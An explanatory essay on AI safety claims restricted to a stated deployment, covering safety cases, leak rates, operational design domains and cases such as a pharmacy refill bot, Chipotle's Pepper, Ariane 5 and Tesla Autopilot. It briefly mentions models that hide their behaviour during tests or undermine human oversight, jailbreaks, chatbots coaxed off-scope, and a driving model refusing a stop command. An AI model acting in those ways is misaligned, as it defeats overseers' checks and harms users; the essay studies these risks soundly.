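# Safety claims limited to a stated deployment, and AI capabilities that reach beyond it

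## What a deployment-restricted safety claim says and how it can fail

A deployment-restricted safety claim is a claim that an AI system is safe enough when used under certain conditions, such as for particular tasks, with particular tools or by particular users. Such claims matter most for products that run on general-purpose language models. The same model can hold a conversation, write software and discuss medicine, but a company that builds a product on it usually needs only a few of its abilities and wants to vouch only for the safety of those.

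Suppose a pharmacy chain licenses a general-purpose language model to serve as the customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant gives opening hours, checks whether prescriptions are ready and takes refill orders. The chain tests it on these tasks, finds few errors and concludes that it is safe to deploy. But the model was also trained on a lot of pharmacology and computer code. If a customer asks how many tablets are too many, or asks for a Python script, the model can answer, but the chain's tests did not measure how good such answers are.

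### What a safety case must state

The safety case is a standard form of argument in safety engineering. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operating context. It has to argue for an outcome, so a developer who has followed every rule on a checklist of good practice still has no safety case if the system poses too much risk. Safety cases were tied to a context before they were applied to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

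A safety case's scope is the range of conditions under which it holds. Buhl and colleagues list what a statement of scope should contain, and most of the list applies easily to the pharmacy.

- It describes the system (architecture, training, safeguards) and how people will reach it, for example only through the developer's servers or as a file that anyone can download. The pharmacy would name the model and its version, the instructions it runs under and the website where customers find it.
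- It sorts later changes into those that the safety case still covers and those that call for a new one. Buhl and colleagues mention further training after release and wider access. The pharmacy would have to decide whether adding a telephone line counts.
- It sets a time limit, such as two years.
- It states assumptions, for instance that a safeguard withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.
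- It names excluded uses. Their example is medical diagnosis, probably the first thing a pharmacy would exclude too. Kinney Drugs, a chain in Vermont and New York, attached an exclusion of this kind to a tool that lists the vaccines a customer may be eligible for: according to VermontBiz's *Kinney Drugs introduces 'Ask Burt' virtual assistant to determine vaccine eligibility*, the tool does not provide medical advice.

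Excluding a use from a safety claim does not prevent anyone from using the system that way. Buhl and colleagues add in a footnote that the safety case may need to address how the developer will prevent out-of-scope use. Much of the disagreement about restricted claims is over what that would require.

Buhl and colleagues expect breadth to be the hard part. Developers have so far released frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, for open-ended use, and nobody can examine every way such a model might do harm. Their illustrative safety case is broad, covering a model open to anyone with a free online account. It allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and better surrounding software, and the developer has to prepare a new case once improvements exceed that allowance. For more capable systems, they write, developers may have to limit their safety cases to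 specific applications instead of arguing for general release. But they also note that assessment methods may improve enough to keep a broad scope defensible, and that both developers and the public gain when a safety case covers more uses.

### Kinds of restriction

The pharmacy can narrow its claim along several lines at once.

| Restriction | What the pharmacy might state | What would hold it in place |
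|---|---|---|
| Task | The assistant deals with opening hours, refills and delivery | Instructions to the model; a filter on topics |
| Tool | It can call the refill system and no other program | The software that connects the model to other programs |
| Access | It cannot open a customer's full medical record | Access rights on the database |
| Knowledge | It answers only from the chain's own documents | Instructions; or a model that never learned anything else |
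| User | Only registered adult customers may use it | A login |
| Time | The claim lapses after a year, or when the model changes | A date in the safety case, and somebody who acts on it |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims that safety cases make. Limits on task and user mostly fall under what it calls constrained claims. One of its examples is the claim that a system is safe for text-only inputs from internal data sources when used by authorised employees. Makers of self-driving cars call the corresponding set of conditions an operational design domain. For limits on time, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "deployment window" to mean the period for which the safety case holds, after which regulators would have to reassess the system.

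Lee and colleagues call a claim "capability-limited" only if it rests on limits to what the system can do, and they divide these limits into control-based and intrinsic ones. Under control-based limits, which come from outside the model, the system cannot send commands to industrial equipment, cannot connect to the internet or external databases, can run only approved tools, or handles text but not images or sound. Intrinsic limits are in the model itself. A knowledge-limited system "cannot retrieve or deduce information outside the approved knowledge base", and a goal-limited one cannot start tasks on its own.

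An engineer can check most limits outside the pharmacy's model like any other software, by reading the access rights and testing whether they hold. But these limits last only as long as people leave them in place, and the chain may well connect the assistant to another database next spring because customers want it. A limit inside the model stays with the model wherever it is used, but it is much harder to establish. The pharmacy could not honestly claim a knowledge limit here, because telling the model to answer from the chain's documents did not remove its knowledge of pharmacology.

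Refusals are awkward to classify because the customer sees the same message whichever kind of limit produced it. Lee and colleagues count the limit as intrinsic if training has made the model decline questions about doses, and as control-based if a separate filter blocks them. The filter can fail when somebody reconfigures the website, while the trained refusal can fail when the model's supplier ships an update, possibly without the pharmacy's knowledge.

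### Capability, affordance and permission

A capability is something a system can do if someone directs it to and it has the means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account, in which a model has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines capabilities by what a system can do under ideal conditions, with good prompting and enough resources. By either definition, an assistant that has never discussed a dose with a customer may still be capable of doing so.

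An affordance is a resource or opportunity to act that the surroundings give the system, such as internet access or the ability to run code. The usage goes back to Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* separates a system's absolute capabilities, which are everything it could do given any possible affordances, from its contextual capabilities, which are what it can do now with the affordances it has. If a model has the skills to browse the web but no internet connection, browsing is one of its absolute capabilities but not a contextual one. Connecting the model to the internet adds browsing to its contextual capabilities without changing its absolute capabilities.

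A permission is a rule on how far the system may use an affordance it has. In an example from Stix and colleagues, an AI system can reach a social media site and read its posts but is not permitted to publish any. A system can also have permission to publish but no way to reach the site.

At the pharmacy, the model's knowledge of dosing schedules is a capability, its connection to the prescription database is an affordance, and the rule that it may look up a refill date but not change a dose is a permission. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for autonomous robots, distinguishes capability, which belongs to the system and stays the same wherever it works, from permission, which depends on the place, the people and the oversight there. On this view, being able to administer medication does not give a robot the authority to do so in a clinic. A restricted safety claim leaves the model's capabilities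 unchanged and relies on affordances and permissions to keep them from causing harm.

### Two claims in one

When the pharmacy calls its assistant safe, it is making two claims. The in-scope claim is that the assistant is safe enough as long as customers use it for opening hours, refills and delivery. The scope premise is that actual use will stay within those conditions. The pharmacy needs both to conclude that the assistant is safe enough to switch on. Clymer and colleagues' procedure has a separate step for the scope premise, in which developers must justify their assumptions about the deployment before they examine the AI's behaviour. One of their examples is the assumption that companies allowed to train the model further will follow the terms of service.

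Either part can fail while the other holds, and 2026 supplied a case of each.

In May, Kinney Drugs introduced an assistant called Burt for calls and refills. Its stated job was to handle "routine, non-clinical interactions" (Valley News, 2026). *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency* (Alfred, 2026) describes a customer who got calls nearly every day asking her to approve a refill. She could not make out the name of the drug, but approved the refill because she assumed she must have run out, and ended up with four bottles of something she takes twice a week. Other customers told Alfred, in an article that Valley News (2026) republished, that the system had ordered incorrect dosages and could not find the accounts of longtime patients. In August the chain went back to its old touch-tone telephone menu and kept the AI only for refill texts to patients who opt in. The evidence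 comes from about a dozen customers and includes no error rate, though the chain's president conceded that the tool had caused problems. Nobody in these accounts had steered Burt outside its stated job, which included refills. If the customers are right, the in-scope claim was therefore false, and restricting Burt to its task would not have prevented the errors.

Burt also shows why the wording of a scope matters. Ordering a refill is routine office work, but getting the dose wrong is a clinical matter. If "non-clinical" isn't defined in advance, a company can defend its in-scope claim after any accident by calling the accident clinical and therefore out of scope.

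Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, failed the other way, by handling requests outside its scope. Gizmodo reported that developers discovered in March that it would answer complex coding questions and write Python as well as take burrito orders. The scope premise would have been false even if Pepper had taken every order correctly. Chipotle soon fixed the problem, and CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated it as a minor embarrassment, because it held that such lapses become serious only when they involve pricing, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. Gap's shopping chatbot strayed further from its purpose. McLaughlin and Holmes, in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, report that somebody got it to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, after which Sierra, the company whose software ran it, apologised to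 Gap. A similar lapse is more likely to be serious at a pharmacy, where questions just outside the chatbot's scope are very often requests for regulated advice.

The scope premise gets too little attention in published safety cases. Among the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, conditional claims supported by test results were the most common form, and at most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring of the system in operation. Without such monitoring, a developer has little way of learning that the system is being used outside the scope.

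### What a small leak does to the total

The two parts combine in a simple formula. Take one session with the assistant as the unit, and let "in" and "out" stand for use inside and outside the scope:

P(harm) = P(in) × P(harm | in) + P(out) × P(harm | out)

P(harm | in) is the chance of harm in a session that stays within the scope, which the pharmacy's tests are meant to measure. P(out) is the leak rate, the share of sessions that fall outside the scope despite the boundary.

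The following numbers are invented but not absurd. Inside the scope, one session in a million does harm. One session in a thousand leaks. Outside the scope, where the assistant may be giving dosing advice that nobody has tested, one session in a hundred does harm. The first term is 0.999 × 0.000001, just under one in a million. The second is 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million. The total is about eleven in a million, which is eleven times the figure that the pharmacy's tests support. About ten elevenths of that total comes from the one session in a thousand that leaks.

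Varying the inputs shows where effort would pay.

| Change | Harmful sessions per million |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0 |
| Halve the harm inside the scope | 10.5 |
| Cut the leak rate to one in ten thousand | 2.0 |
| Cut the harm outside the scope to one in a thousand | 2.0 |
| Double both the leak rate and the harm outside | 41.0 |

The chain's engineers would probably keep working on the refill dialogue out of habit, but this would hardly reduce the total harm. As a rule of thumb, leaks cause more harm than everything inside the scope once the leak rate exceeds the ratio of in-scope harm to out-of-scope harm. That ratio is one in ten thousand here, so a boundary that holds 99.9 per cent of the time leaks ten times too often.

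Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used the same sum in *Probing the Improbable* for a related worry, that the argument in a risk report may be wrong. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe given a flaw, the real figure is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. They grant that extra uncertainty might as easily lower a middling estimate as raise it, but point out that when the stated risk is tiny, almost any alternative value is higher. The same holds for leaks. Pepper's Python scripts probably hurt nobody, and a leak into a harmless area is no cause for concern. But the safer a system is inside its scope, the fewer areas outside it are comparably harmless.

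The two uses of the formula call for different evidence. The pharmacy can estimate a leak rate, which is a frequency, by reading a sample of its chat logs, but the chance that an argument has a flaw is a degree of confidence and can't be counted. The leak rate can also change quickly. After developers found out about Pepper and the story spread online, the share of its users who wanted code presumably rose, so the previous month's rate would have been a poor estimate of the new one.

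### Why a more capable model makes the problem harder

Kinney's old touch-tone menu had a leak rate of practically zero. Callers could press keys to order a refill or reach a pharmacist, but no sequence of keys would get the menu to discuss a drug interaction. A language model accepts any question, and the better it answers, the more reason people have to ask. CP24's *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026) reports Canadian Medical Association survey findings suggesting that about half of Canadians use AI tools to diagnose or treat their health problems, although only 27 per cent trust AI to give accurate health information. Some of them will ask a pharmacy's chatbot about more than opening hours, so a leak rate of one in a thousand seems optimistic.

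The Canadian retailer Loblaw chose a wider scope for its own assistant, PC Chat, which is designed to answer general health questions. Its makers drew on more than a thousand Canadian clinical sources, and patients can link their pharmacy records to it. A wider scope turns many leaks into ordinary use, but the in-scope safety claim then has to cover health advice. Either choice matters more at high volume. PC Chat handled over 100,000 questions in its first week, CP24 reports. If the imaginary pharmacy had that many sessions a week, the rates above would mean about one harmful session every week, compared with one every ten weeks if nothing leaked.

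Each leak can also do more harm when the system is more competent. A weak chatbot that gets a question about doses replies that it did not understand, whereas a strong one gives a fluent, specific answer that the customer may act on. More can go wrong when the system can act as well as talk. *ARC* argues that a robot under remote control does harm only when its operator does, while one with more autonomy can do harm through its own errors for a long time before anybody notices. It concludes that the evidence required should rise with the autonomy sought.

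This pattern doesn't always hold. A better model may also be better at recognising a question about doses and sending the customer to a pharmacist, and when it does answer, it may be right more often. Each model has to be measured to find out which effect is larger. When the pharmacy switches to a stronger model, its in-scope tests will look as good as before or better, but its old figures for leaks and for harm outside the scope will no longer apply.

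People disagree about how to handle this problem and fall into roughly four groups. The first would claim safety only within a stated context and gather evidence that the model is used only there. The second wants developers to assess everything a model could do, for example with an inability argument, which tries to show that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. The third would restrict who may use the model, and the fourth would narrow the model's own capabilities. They differ on whether competence and behaviour carry over to untested settings, whether a system can gain tools it was not given, and whether anyone can show that a boundary will hold over time.

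## The case for claiming safety only within a stated context

The first of these views comes from safety engineering, where a hazard is a potential source of harm. Whether something can do harm depends on who is near it and what they are doing. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, consider the same robot in a factory and in a care home. The robot is more dangerous in the care home, because a bump that a factory worker in steel-capped boots barely notices can break a ninety-year-old's hip.

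The safety of a language model's reply also depends on where the model is used. In a chat window, refusing a request is usually the most cautious thing a model can do. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested models that interpret a driver's commands. They ran Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns speech into vehicle actions, with each of four language models on thirty spoken commands. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it could not assist with that request. This was one refusal in a test on a laptop, so it doesn't establish a failure rate, and the three newer models all chose to stop. But a reply that is harmless on a pharmacy's website could kill someone at a junction, and nobody could find that out by studying the reply alone.

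By this reasoning, "this model is safe" is an incomplete claim, like "this ladder is long enough". Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, holds that claims about the safety of software mean nothing without the context in which it operates. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, builds on Leveson and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. For many safety-critical settings, it recommends avoiding general-purpose models and building something simpler.

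### How a setting yields a requirement

The most detailed version of this view comes from the University of York. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) proposes a template for safety cases called BIG, for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top level argues that deploying the system is ethically acceptable, including who benefits and who bears the risk. The next level covers the whole system in its surroundings, and the one below that covers the AI model. At the system level, developers have to argue that the system stays safe enough inside its operating context and, separately, that it stays safe enough outside it. The template therefore does not take the scope premise for granted. A pharmacy that followed it would have to explain what its assistant does when a customer asks about doses.

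Engineers then use the harms that could occur in the setting to set numerical limits they can test. Habli and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors know that a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can injure the patient. The researchers therefore counted how often the system recommended a jump of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. Across 2,160 dose changes, clinicians had made such jumps in 3 per cent of cases and the system recommended them in 35 per cent. After the researchers changed the training to penalise large jumps, the system's rate fell to 8 per cent, which is still almost three times the clinicians' rate, so the example doesn't show that the system is safe. It does show how a safety requirement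 can depend on the setting, since the threshold comes from intensive care and no general test of the model would have included it.

The stated context also has to match actual practice. In another of their examples, hospital procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse starts an infusion, but in emergencies nurses start the drug first and the doctor writes the prescription later. An AI system that insisted on the prescription would follow the documented procedure but could delay treatment for the patients who most need it.

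### Sound software in a different rocket

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is a classic case of a safety argument that failed when the setting changed. About forty seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software that had worked on the earlier Ariane 4.

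The software belonged to the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and motion. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below this limit. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

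The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to save processor time, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those values small. They were right for Ariane 4, but the specification for the reused unit contained no Ariane 5 trajectory data. Nobody tested the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight until after the accident, when the test reproduced the failure.

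The faulty routine aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It kept running because on Ariane 4 this had made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown. The board recommended that no software function should run in flight unless it is needed, and that engineers should look for implicit assumptions in all the flight software. The first recommendation is as much an argument for removing a system's unneeded capabilities as for stating its context.

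### What a model cannot know about its user

York's examples are mostly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about deliberate misuse. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link, may say only that a project deadline is near and that the details are in the attachment. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Likewise, most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about biology in general. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences should mostly be placed where attackers use a model's output, as spam filters and lists of malicious websites are. They also see promise in companies reviewing accounts after the fact, since hundreds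 of queries from one user reveal more about intent than a single query.

They allow for exceptions. They want the model itself to refuse to produce output that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures that aren't misuse, and they set aside overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, for which they think studying models makes sense. The pharmacy could not cite them as a reason to skip testing what its model knows about doses. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply posted under the name Cullen, agrees with many of their points but objects to blanket statements, because some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its deployment, and deciding which takes judgement.

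Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in early 2024, when most people used these models to produce text. Their phishing argument is weaker for an AI agent that writes the email, builds the web page behind the link and collects the passwords, because that agent has most of the context. But an attacker can still split the work among several accounts.

### How an operational design domain works

If a safety claim depends on a setting, someone has to define that setting precisely enough to test. Makers of automated vehicles do this with an operational design domain. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) describe its two parts, a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists parameters, such as speed, rainfall and time of day, with a range for each. The ontology states how the parameters constrain one another. For example,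 a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. Engineers need both parts because a car may be safe at 110 kilometres an hour and safe in heavy rain, but not safe at that speed in heavy rain.

The domain determines which evidence is relevant. Testers divide it into scenarios, each covering part of its range of conditions. Driving at night in the rain, for example, covers times between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and any precipitation above zero. They then choose exact starting values and run the scenario in simulation, on a test track or on the road. To support a claim about the whole domain, the runs have to include combinations of extreme conditions as well as typical ones, because even a million miles in sunshine are poor evidence about fog.

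Something or somebody has to notice when conditions fall outside the domain. A monitor can compare sensor readings with the permitted ranges. Who acts on the result depends on the car's level of automation, which the industry rates on a scale from the engineering association SAE International. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises constantly and is responsible for noticing when the system can't handle the conditions. A Level 3 car asks the driver to take over when it is about to leave its domain. A Level 4 car has to reach a low-risk state without help, for instance by pulling over and stopping.

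Experts usually write the domain early in development, and they miss things. Christensen and colleagues point out that some ranges are obvious but that the dependencies among parameters can be almost impossible to state in advance, particularly where weather is involved. They propose deriving the domain from recorded operating data. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the method combines the N functions into one score:

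α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The score is close to 1 if x lies near at least one recorded condition, and close to 0 if it lies far from all of them. The new condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold, which engineers set using held-back data. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method narrows the bells that contribute most until the score drops. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on one aviation case. The method always gives the same domain for the same data, which helps with certification. But it only identifies the conditions that the records cover, so engineers still need separate evidence that the system is safe in them.

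### A domain that the car did not enforce

Tesla's manuals reserved the steering function of Autopilot, a Level 2 system, for highways and other limited-access roads and required an attentive driver, but the car let people switch it on elsewhere. In May 2016 a Model S on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The highway had junctions, so it was not a limited-access road and lay outside the domain stated in the manuals. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, asked makers of Level 2 systems to build in safeguards that limit use to the conditions the systems are designed for.

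In March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry on another Florida highway in much the same way. Tesla told the board that domain limits don't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. The board was not persuaded, and it listed the federal regulator's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers had such safeguards as a contributing factor in the crash.

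The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its own inquiry in August 2021 because of an accumulation of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot struck stationary emergency vehicles, according to its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). NHTSA later reported that its investigators had asked Tesla and its competitors for details of their operational design domains and how they keep drivers engaged. The investigators reviewed 956 crashes, according to The Washington Times (2024). IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* divides the relevant ones into three groups. In 211 crashes, the front of the car hit something an attentive driver would have had time to deal with. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering function, and in 145 it left the road because of poor traction.

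NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla argued that drivers were responsible for staying within the system's limits, but the regulator held that a manufacturer that can foresee drivers exceeding those limits has to do something about it. Product-safety law often treats intended use in a similar way.

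Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023. In its filing, which NHTSA quotes, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update meant to improve those controls and keep drivers' attention on the road. NHTSA closed its inquiry in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because some of the update required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it. By late January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, almost 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the update works, which is the subject of the second inquiry.

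Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, has raised similar questions. Electrek reports that NHTSA has stepped up an investigation covering 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The investigation focuses on the system's failure to warn drivers when glare or fog blinds its cameras, which would be a failure to detect the edge of the domain. In June 2026 the regulator also began a special investigation after a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). Felber (2026), in *Tödlicher Tesla-Unfall in Houston*, describes conflicting accounts of the cause and reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, denies that Autopilot was to blame.

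### Domains for general-purpose models

Safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) proposes extending operational design domains beyond vehicles to general multi-modal models, which handle several kinds of material such as text and images. The security firm Trail of Bits first published the paper, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, in March 2023. It appeared again in June 2026, with GPT-3 and Bard still among its examples.

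Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model without a defined operating domain, because the model has too many possible applications. Aviation offers a precedent, since regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. A general model should therefore get a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Even when several uses share the same risk, its causes and consequences may differ between them.

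The domain has five basic categories. The pharmacy from the previous section might fill them in like this.

| Khlaaf's category | What it covers | Example for the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Human health: ordering refills |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, from customers to those who label data | A customer ordering for an elderly parent |
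| Vector | Where in the system a harm can start, such as data, model or interface | The chat window |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that a failure may hit harder | Age and disability |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Prescription records |

Assessors go through combinations of these categories and ask what could go wrong in each. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represent darker skin, so it may mistake a cancer for a benign mark. The assessors score each hazard for severity, from minor to catastrophic, and for frequency, from improbable to frequent. Khlaaf rates the skin-cancer hazard "critical" and "probable". The assessors then choose mitigations and score the hazard again, repeating this until no unacceptable risk remains.

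The procedure would probably have helped Kinney Drugs, where customers accused the refill assistant of ordering wrong doses. An assessor filling in the row for users would soon have considered elderly patients with many prescriptions. But the scores require frequencies, and Khlaaf leaves estimating them to future research because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. A company with forty uses for one model would also need forty assessments, which Khlaaf would presumably consider justified.

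### Why language is harder than weather

Khlaaf's categories help people find hazards before deployment, but they don't give a running system a way to check whether it is still inside its domain. That check is the part of the driving method that is hard to apply to language. Driving conditions can be described by parameters such as the rate of rain in millimetres per hour or whether a road has junctions. An open text box accepts any sentence, and there is no agreed set of parameters for measuring every sentence. Christensen and colleagues' method needs such a set because it treats each operating condition as a point described by continuous numbers.

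Engineers could try to build a monitor that measures how far a new question is from the ones in the test set, since language models already represent similar sentences as similar lists of numbers. This might well catch a request for Python code sent to a pharmacy chatbot. But similar wording doesn't imply similar risk. "How many tablets are in my refill?" and "How many tablets can I take?" share most of their words, but only the first is within the scope. The second may come from a patient who has mislaid the leaflet or from someone contemplating an overdose. Narayanan and Kapoor use their phishing argument to show that safety depends on context, but it also implies that the system often can't tell from the text which context it is in.

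Autopilot's domain required an attentive driver. A car with a good map can check whether a road has junctions, but it can only estimate whether the driver is paying attention. Most of the conditions that matter for a language product are facts about the user, which are similarly hard to check.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by defining the domain by the system's actions instead of by words. The pharmacy's assistant may receive any sentence, but if the refill system accepts only orders that match an existing prescription, the set of possible orders is finite and engineers can test it. Talk2Drive has a similar design, in which the language model responds to a command by choosing a script for the car to run. But a permitted action can still be the wrong one, as the experiment by Feakins and colleagues shows. In one run the speech recogniser returned nothing for "Slow down and move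 to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. In another the recogniser turned an English sentence into Welsh, and the system issued an action anyway. Both actions were on the permitted list. The approach also doesn't help with products that give advice, because there the words themselves do the harm.

### Dividing the work between model maker and integrator

The York group responds by splitting responsibility for safety between the model maker and the integrator, the company that builds the model into a product. McDermid and colleagues call the model maker's part, the safety of a model apart from any application, "upstream", and the integrator's part, the safety of a product in its context of use, "downstream". In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) grant that general-purpose AI can exceed the bounds of established, context-specific methods,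 and they set out upstream and downstream considerations for integrators who build on closed models.

Habli and colleagues at York accept that the model itself also needs assurance, writing that "Context is Key, but Capability Assurance is Essential". A model that hides its behaviour during tests or undermines human oversight is a concern in every application, and they want high confidence that models do not do this. They liken such problems to a common cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards or systems at once. Ariane 5's identical backup unit is an example. A flaw in a widely used model would be another, since it would reach the pharmacy and the carmaker at the same time.

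The downstream integrator has to choose a suitable model, test it where it will be used and add safeguards. Such testing reveals problems that hardly matter elsewhere. In the Talk2Drive experiment, the fastest model took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 50 metres. The slowest response, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds, during which the same car would travel almost three kilometres. A delay that long would annoy a chatbot's users, but it makes the model unsuitable for a car.

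In their safety argument for voice-controlled driving, Feakins and colleagues mark the parts on evaluating and monitoring the model as incomplete, and they say it is unclear how a safety monitor would work. Carmakers used to be able to demand evidence about how a supplier had collected data and trained a model. They see almost none of this evidence for a closed general-purpose model, and many of the available guardrails are plain-language instructions telling the model how to behave.

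The missing evidence would have to come from model makers, and the York group thinks their safety cases focus on the wrong thing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the line of work that began with Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues, who recommend safety cases partly because nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use them. The critics argue that this reason is much weaker if the AI version leaves out those industries' practice of collecting evidence throughout a system's life. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They say a frontier safety case tends to begin when the model is finished and to report that testers found nothing wrong.

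The critics also object to how these safety cases choose hazards. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The critics ask whether a subtly wrong goal learned in training would count as a hazard only once its expected damage passed that threshold, and who would decide. They would prefer developers to list hazards first, remove those they can, reduce the others and name someone who accepts the remaining risk. For knowledge about biological weapons, this would mean examining the training data before relying on the model to refuse requests.

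The criticism of timing seems right, and it matters especially for restricted claims, because an integrator can repeat a maker's final tests but cannot reconstruct the training. The appeal to tradition is weaker, because doing everything the older industries do would not guarantee a sound argument. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. They also cite the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how a safety case can degenerate into paperwork.

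McDermid and colleagues take up a model from the car industry for the handover between maker and integrator. A supplier may develop a "safety element out of context", such as a braking controller, before knowing which car it will go into. The supplier states the assumptions under which the part is safe, and the carmaker has to check that they hold in the actual vehicle. Had Ariane 4's guidance unit come with a stated limit on horizontal velocity, someone could have quickly compared it with Ariane 5's flight path. But a braking controller has a single function, and its supplier can guess most of what a carmaker will want from it. A company that sells a language model for almost any purpose has far fewer assumptions to state, and the pharmacy has little power to make it state more. Feakins and colleagues raise but do not answer the question of what model makers owe to integrators, including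 those who may have legal duties for high-risk uses without access to the model's internals.

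## The case for assessing everything a general model could do

A company that sells a language model for almost any purpose can't list the settings in which people will use it. Some researchers conclude that the company should find out the worst the model could do, whoever uses it, instead of trying to predict uses. A safety claim would then rest on what the model can do with good tools and a skilled, determined user, because it will probably have both eventually.

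If a developer shows that a model could not do serious harm anywhere, a leak matters little. In the formula for leaks, P(harm | out) is then small, whereas the pharmacy chain tries to keep P(out), the leak rate, small. The developer's claim also still holds after a new tool, a jailbreak or the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), any of which would invalidate a claim restricted to one deployment. One assessment also serves every customer, whereas Khlaaf's method needs a new one for each use. According to a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, rules tied to uses can be much more onerous than rules tied to models.

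This approach works best for harms that take skill. Breaking into a power company's network is difficult, so a model that lacks the skill can't help anyone do it. Telling a customer the wrong dose takes no skill, and a weak model may do it more often than a strong one. No test of maximum ability would have found the refill errors that Kinney's customers reported. Work on showing that models are unable to cause harm therefore concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and AI systems that escape human control. The pharmacy would still have to test its assistant for ordinary mistakes.

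### What a system can do and what it can reach

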